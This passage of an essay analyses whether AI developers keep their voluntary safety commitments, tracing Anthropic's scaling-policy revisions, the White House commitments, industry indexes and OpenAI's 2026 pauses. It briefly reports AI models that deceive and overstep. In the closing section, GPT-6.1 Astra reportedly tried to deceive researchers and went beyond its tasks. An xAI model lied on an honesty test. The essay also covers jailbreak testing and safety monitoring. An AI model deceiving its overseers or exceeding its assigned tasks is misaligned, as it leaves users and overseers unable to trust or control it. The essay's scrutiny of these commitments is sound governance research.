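In reply to Brunsson, Christensen and colleagues accept that hypocrisy is a normal result of conflicting demands, and that talk can pacify critics while a company carries on as before. But they object that he looks at too short a period. The equality council may let managers postpone action this year, but its members may also collect figures on pay, and employees may start to ask what it has achieved. Christensen and colleagues think Brunsson has replaced the naive belief that talk leads to action with an equally simple belief that it prevents action. They say he recognizes that hypocrisy can be unstable and that talk can gradually turn into action, but treats this as the exception. They also cite research by Bromley and Powell on policies that organizations adopted only for show and later carried out because outsiders used them to apply pressure.

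This criticism is fair to the school example, which covers less than a year, but less fair to Brunsson's research as a whole. His 1986 article draws on an eight-year study of the town, which he calls Runtown, and describes periods of debate and paralysis that alternated with periods of action. The town argued for seven years about which direction to expand in, and started expanding only when almost everyone agreed. It is not clear that the talk made the action come sooner.

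Christensen and colleagues also concede that talk can offset the need for action, and that this is especially a risk when the action is complex and extends into an unknown future. AI safety fits that description at least as well as the cocoa trade, where they saw the danger. They expect most critics to regard the changes they describe at companies such as Shell as "too slow and too late", and they do not show that those critics are wrong.

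A longer period helps their case only if the wait does little harm. Suppose Larkfield's weak protections carry a 0.5% chance of a serious incident in the next six months, and that its critics will shame it into fixing them within two years. If the chance stays the same, the total risk over the two years is about 2%. But if Larkfield's models improve so fast that the chance doubles every six months, the total is about 7%, and more than half of it falls in the last six months. A rule that forced the company to fix the protections after one year would avoid most of that risk. The delay would therefore be harmful even though the theory of aspirational talk correctly predicted that Larkfield would fix its protections.

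The real numbers are unknown, but AI has moved faster than the industries where researchers have studied such commitments. Responsible Care took more than a decade to get outside verification. OpenAI's Astra crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold about three years after the first developer published a framework.

Laws also take time to write, and the dangers they target may have changed by the time they take effect. Waiting for a company to live up to its words leaves people worse off only if they could have got better protection sooner in another way. If no law was on its way, Larkfield's slow improvement is better than none. The argument about delay therefore depends on whether voluntary commitments hold back laws, an empirical question that neither theory can settle.

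### What each account predicts

The two accounts predict different conduct by a developer, although some conduct fits both. The predictions about revisions and outside checking follow closely from the theories. Christensen and colleagues want commitments to become more precise as the work proceeds, and Meyer and Rowan expect organizations with ceremonial policies to minimize inspection.

The prediction about laws is more of an inference. A developer that keeps expensive commitments has a reason to want its competitors bound by them too, while one that publishes a framework mainly for legitimacy has little to gain from a law that would enforce it. But a developer might also support a law because it requires only what the company already does, so its support is most informative when the law would require it to change its practices.

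| | If ambitious words improve practice | If words buy legitimacy or replace action | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of revisions** | Commitments become more precise and at least as demanding | Commitments become vaguer or weaker as models approach a threshold, or stay the same while practice drifts away | A looser threshold with a plausible technical reason |
| **When a commitment becomes costly** | The developer bears the cost, or gives its reasons and a new date | The developer reinterprets, drops or ignores the commitment | A delay of a few weeks |
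| **Outside checking** | The developer invites experts to test whether its protections work and publishes bad results too | The developer avoids checks or limits them to procedure | A review by an auditor the developer chose, with only a summary made public |
| **Laws that would bind the developer** | It supports laws that would enforce its commitments, including ones it finds hard to meet | It opposes them or works to weaken them | Support for a law that copies its existing framework |

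## Anthropic's scaling policy as a test of both accounts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best single case for testing these predictions. It is the oldest safety framework, the company has publicly revised it eight times, and the man who led the largest revision has described from the inside how the old text affected the company. It also contained a promise to stop building models if Anthropic's protections weren't ready, which is the kind of commitment on which the two accounts differ most.

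### The commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It paired levels of model ability with sets of protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the right protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's protections kept the risk acceptable.

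The policy's escape clause was narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause much broader, so that the commitment to pause depended on what competitors did. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

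### Revisions before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy, and its policy page lists four small lapses (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, the company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version of the policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval led to rushed work, which is believable, but it closed the gap between its policy and its practice by changing the policy. In March 2025 it dropped another commitment, to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

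The revision of May 14, 2025 is harder to judge. It changed the security standard for ASL-3, a set of protections that Anthropic activated that month. The standard had never required protection against theft of model weights by highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak anyone could use than from stolen weights.

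That is a plausible technical reason, and such a change fits both accounts according to the table of predictions. But Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. Its staff had also disagreed about whether the standard covered technical employees with authorized access to the weights, and the man who led the 2026 revision later judged that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

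### What the policy did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He gave his view of the effects of Anthropic's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself, not the company. One of his original aims was to create a forcing function, a public target that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off.

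Karnofsky thinks this worked for jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like the policy. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that screen requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners who offered the models on other platforms to run the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky believes the work got done because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to it, and because a Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

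Karnofsky also describes something close to moral entrapment. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it published a report explaining why it believed they were good enough. Later, when colleagues considered weakening a filter or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. Unlike Haack and colleagues, who studied the banks from outside, he watched this pressure influence particular decisions.

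His account still needs some discounting because he works for the company, led the revision he is defending, and has no comparison case, such as a similar developer without a policy. His explanation of the jailbreak work is an impression, though a well-informed one. He is also unsure whether the goal was worth all the effort that went into it.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubts that the effort achieved much. He thinks someone can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. He admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question. If he is right, Anthropic closed the gap between policy and practice but left much of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

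Karnofsky reports mixed results on security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to work hard on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy files as large as a model's weights. He considers the hiring good and the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attacks.

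### Requirements that were out of reach

The next set of protections, ASL-4, had a worse effect. People understood it to require defending model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in that time without pausing development, potentially for years.

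The requirement no longer created urgency. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the threshold stayed far away. The requirement also distorted the company's judgment of its own models. If Anthropic had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

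Public documents show that one of those decisions was close. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to publish an affirmative case for a model's safety once the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative case.

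Christensen and colleagues hardly discuss this problem. They expect a company under pressure either to improve its practice or to make excuses. But a company with a conditional commitment can also decide that the condition hasn't arisen, and it needs no excuse if it measures the condition itself. The more burdensome the commitment, the stronger the temptation to do this.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic released the new version on February 24, 2026. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and keeps the same structure. The company argues that the overall risk depends on every leading developer. In its view, if one of them paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

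The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop well-resourced, state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

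The commitment to pause partly survives in that last case. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This will rarely apply while several developers have similarly capable models.

Anthropic intends two new kinds of document to make up for what it removed. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, alignment, protection against misuse, and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic has promised to grade its progress on them publicly.

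### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes from the old policy that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for the world record. By this standard, resistance to jailbreaks was a good target and ASL-4 security was a bad one.

He thinks a target can be effective without a threat to halt development. Under the new policy, a team that misses a Roadmap goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and may get worse performance reviews. He considers that a strong incentive, though weaker than the old one. He thinks the old policy was effective mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as effective.

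Christensen and colleagues would recognize this mechanism, but they are more tolerant of ideals that a company can't reach. Karnofsky was too in 2023, when he doubted that a company could secure its weights against state hackers in time if AI advanced very fast, but thought it would still be good to agree on the aim and start working toward it. By his account, the result at Anthropic was vague plans and pressure to misjudge the risk. His account covers only one company, but it is some of the most direct evidence that an ideal can be too ambitious to help.

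Anthropic set its Roadmap goals as Brunsson would expect of an organization that really wants to take a difficult action. Before announcing each goal, its planners asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was feasible.

It is less clear how much publishing the goals matters. Annoyed leaders and performance reviews would motivate staff just as well if the goals appeared only in an internal memo. In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to publish a follow-up goal on how long it keeps customers' data because it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure. Publicity probably matters most when leaders are tempted to drop a goal, because nobody inside the company can hold them to it through a performance review.

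### The critics and the replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under the new policy the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models it would release. The old policy had required particular protections. The new one mostly requires a good argument, and Anthropic judges whether the argument is good. He thought the most important soft commitments were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the rule that senior leaders, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust get a say over big advances in capability.

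Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text requires the Risk Reports or Roadmaps to be good. He expects outsiders to compare what companies publish, so that a good report from Anthropic puts pressure on the others. That depends on outsiders who can tell a good report from a bad one. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry lacked such "informed outsiders."

The reader who doubted the jailbreak work wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds. He had predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, and employees had dismissed this. He accepts that the policy's text always allowed revisions but considers the change a meaningful breach of a promise.

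Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise away key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This describes the second version better than the first, whose escape clause covered only an extreme emergency. He also admits that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. On Scanlon's view of promises, a revision clause doesn't cancel an assurance that a company deliberately gives people who want one. Employees chatting at events may have had no authority to give that assurance, but the company knew what people believed and could have corrected them.

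Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but they later changed their minds. Their main concern was that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted scrutiny and possibly regulators, whereas Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it calls the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They also feared that other developers would weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return.

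After a closer look they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it wasn't going to, it could either keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the commitment openly and explain why. They preferred that Anthropic drop it, partly because keeping it would tempt the company to argue that its models added little to the risk. They also valued the new information about models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they thought the company could have committed to more things within its power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

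Their argument is sound if Anthropic wouldn't have paused, but nobody will find out now that the company has revised its policy. Karnofsky is confident that no leading developer would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. Yet he also writes about the "daily costs" of the old one, and a commitment that everyone expected to be broken wouldn't have been much of a burden. The old wording made Anthropic uncomfortable enough to change it.

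Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a weaker commitment is a betrayal. This one took him a year to get through, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't revise its policy casually. But outsiders can't fully judge the merits, because the strongest reasons for the change were the pressure on staff and the poor prospects for ASL-4, which were visible mainly to people inside the company.

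### The Roadmap's first goals

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and an archive of old goals in their original wording, so readers can check whether a goal got easier. By October 19, 2026, it had closed seven goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start long-term security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29 |
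| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met, according to an entry dated July 8 |
| Study how the company would work under extreme security | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Mostly met, but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Check that Claude's training and behavior follow its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
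| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |

The two goals Anthropic reported meeting in April were easy. One required it only to choose projects and start them, and the other to write a report. The company had said it was highly confident of meeting both.

The jailbreak goal was harder. In the original entry, included in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence and called the task a research problem. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of people who had tried to break the same filters for a reward. Across eight test questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.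 This is an achievement in testing, but it doesn't by itself make the filters harder to break, and Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result.

Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security by four and a half months because it wanted the staff for more basic security work. It announced the delay ten days before the deadline and gave its reasons and a new date, as Christensen and colleagues would want a company to do.

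Anthropic handled the alignment goal less well. It had planned to test its own arguments for Claude's safety thoroughly, and admitted in October that it had done so less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against Claude's published principles, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason, but the company then retired the whole goal without setting a new one, which left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal (Anthropic, 2026). The company has said it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out, but an outsider can't tell whether that is why it retired this one.

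Five goals remained open in October. The largest, due in July 2027, is a broad program of security improvements, of which Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority". Two others are due on January 1, 2027: a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help, and monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company. The remaining two are policy proposals.

### Applying the predictions

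The revisions up to February 2026 mostly support the skeptical account. Anthropic weakened its commitments about future models as its models got closer to needing them, but it has kept the protections already in place.

Later revisions are more mixed, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. Under Anthropic's current definition, one way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. This is more precise than February's wording. But in July Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

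On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself.

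Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about such thresholds once crossing them no longer forced it to pause, and the declaration fits that prediction. It could also have other explanations. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows, and METR had just published a review of Anthropic's August Risk Report arguing that the public version understated how much progress had sped up. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling.

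Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at a similar threshold, but the company dropped that requirement less than nine months before the declaration. In its place was the company's expectation that it would have finished most of its Roadmap goals by this point. It had completed the security research and the jailbreak testing, but the internal monitoring was not due until January and the alignment goal was no longer on the Roadmap.

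Anthropic did then slow down. On November 30 it announced a six-week delay for its latest model so researchers could develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still considers halting development neither feasible nor desirable.

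Although a delay of a few weeks fits both accounts, this one poses a problem for each. Critics who thought Anthropic would never hold back a model without a binding commitment must explain why it did. Supporters of aspirational talk can't attribute the delay to the commitment to pause, because that commitment was no longer in force. A delay lasting well beyond January, while competitors sell similar models, would be much stronger evidence that the company is willing to bear a serious cost.

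Outside checking has improved since February, though from a low level. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. METR read an unredacted section of the August report and was free to disagree in public, which a company interested only in appearances would probably not have arranged. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have also begun working inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

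But the policy still requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The yearly third-party review still covers only procedures. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the main basis for the November declaration. In July the company stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to the fully unredacted reports and instead promised access to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

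Anthropic's position on legislation has shifted toward what the favorable account predicts. In March, Williams and Freund thought the company was doing less to promote regulation than it should, given its own argument about competitors. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on self-improving AI. Some of these measures would force Anthropic to change what it does. But the details of a bill matter more than a list of principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft of the company's own bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

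## How far other AI developers have kept their commitments

Anthropic publishes more about its policy than most of its competitors do about theirs, so its record may not be typical. The widest comparison between companies covers an older and simpler set of commitments. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

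### The White House commitments

In the peer-reviewed *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each a phrase from the commitments. A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only the companies' own disclosures, not leaks or press reports. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

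The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect which companies found it easy to sign. Because the study measured the companies only once, after they had signed, it can't show whether signing changed any company's conduct.

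Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, the best score was two-thirds, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible given those scores.) Only Anthropic had disclosed a program for detecting insider threats. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government.

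Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them. But half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight still averaged 84%. All 16 companies had reported on what their models can do, which is information companies also use to advertise them.

A low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish how they complied, and a company with excellent security has some reason not to reveal the details to potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence that companies protected weights badly, but it does show that the public had almost no information for judging this.

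A high score can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman says the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws was worded so loosely that Google, Microsoft and Meta could comply with programs that excluded jailbreaks. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI still earned the point for internal testing, because the yes-or-no scoring didn't measure how thorough the tests were.

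### The July 2026 review

The White House commitments didn't include a pledge to pause, the kind of pledge on which the two accounts of ambitious talk differ most. In July 2026 several news outlets, citing the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, reported that leading developers were retreating from such pledges. The index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

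The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and five of the nine companies answered its survey. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in six areas. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

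The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. The institute doesn't count the changes, so its finding can't be used to calculate how often companies break or weaken their commitments.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Less worried reviewers might well have given higher grades. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can compare an old pledge to pause with the text that replaced it.

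The companies still talked about pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all of them wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. Until the others agree, a company can make such a statement without having to slow its own work.

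### What changed in four frameworks

OpenAI made its largest changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version barred the company from releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it judged to be high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old version also rated risk after taking protections into account, so this change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to manage the risk that models manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring after release instead.

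The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

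The public acknowledgment is the condition most useful to critics, since OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the clause quietly. The condition that OpenAI stay more careful than its competitor is less useful, because a company can be more careful than a reckless one without being careful. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Anthropic had put a similar clause into its policy six months earlier. Companies can copy one another's escape clauses as well as the ambitious statements that Christensen and colleagues hope they will copy.

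OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained why it could release Astra.

Google DeepMind has strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The company added manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had removed, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). It also extended the framework to the use of models inside the company. But it replaced a measurable threshold for automated AI research with a vaguer one, and the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The institute also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the company's executives agreeing.

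Meta's record is similar. In December 2025, METR quoted Meta's pledge, still in place, to "stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. By summer 2026, the institute listed Meta among the companies that had weakened such pledges. But Meta had also described its risks in more detail, added provisions on loss of control, and risen from sixth to fourth in the index.

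xAI published a fuller framework too, but it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no test results on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found no procedure that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. This is hardly surprising, since xAI describes its thresholds as ones that it "may utilize".

Overall, the frameworks got longer and covered more risks, while the pledges to pause got weaker. Skeptics would expect roughly this, because adding a risk to a list is easier for a company than agreeing to stop. The additions could still matter if they lead to tests companies would not otherwise have run. Companies made many of these additions as legal deadlines approached in California and the European Union, so the law may partly explain them.

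### One breach and two disputes

Companies have also departed from commitments without changing their wording. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has collected.

The clearest case is xAI's. The company met the Seoul deadline with a draft safety framework made up largely of placeholders, and published a more complete version in August 2025. In that version, xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI could also have written an exemption for coding models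 into the framework it had published the week before. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company worked to get that model under 50% or was lucky. If xAI did work on it, the limit had some effect, though the company may have learned to satisfy the test more than to build an honest model.

OpenAI's dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity capability. On one reading of its safety framework, that rating required protections against misalignment. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that it might not appear to have met this requirement. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust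 way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI may well have been describing what its staff originally meant. But a threshold isn't much of a constraint if the company can add a second condition when a model is ready for release, especially one it can't test. If OpenAI only thought of the second condition afterward, it was re-narrating its commitment.

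It is harder to judge whether Google kept its commitment. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

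If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and users had a new model for a week without a public evaluation. But Google may still have done the tests its framework required, because testing a model is separate from publishing the results, and outsiders could only observe whether Google had published them.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. The strongest counterevidence came later that summer, when OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone to join it.

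OpenAI announced the first step on August 7. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold. It therefore paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, citing the framework as the reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same reason that day, but its source was OpenAI.

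On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed two more pauses. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The other pause, still in force at the time, was a hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

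OpenAI paused training that August, but only partly because of its framework. The company said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It also wrote that its new approach went beyond the existing framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company denied that its new protections were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The framework explains the pause in work on Astra well, but OpenAI probably held its largest run at least as much because of the incident as because of the framework.

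OpenAI wrote that these steps caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and much of its work was still waiting for security upgrades in mid-August. The new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a set of models that costs $1 million to run costs about another $200,000 to monitor. If the system raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

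OpenAI also slowed down at an awkward time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The critics who expected profit pressure to override any safety framework would not have predicted this, though they could reply that a short pause may have been the easiest way to reassure investors after the Hugging Face incident.

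Axios also quotes a post in which Sam Altman recalled that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. This looks like moral entrapment, because he gave the company's earlier words as a reason for doing something costly. Minutes showing that OpenAI used this reason when it made the decision would be better evidence, because a chief executive can also cite such words afterward to justify a decision made for other reasons.

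### The model OpenAI didn't release

A month later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, according to the report, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it (summarized by Gangwar, 2026, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security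 concerns*).

The decision left OpenAI without an improved product in a very competitive market. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two cheaper models the week before, so its customers already had something new. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The improved product's faults might also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want software that opens their apps without permission. It is therefore hard to say how much OpenAI gave up for safety alone.

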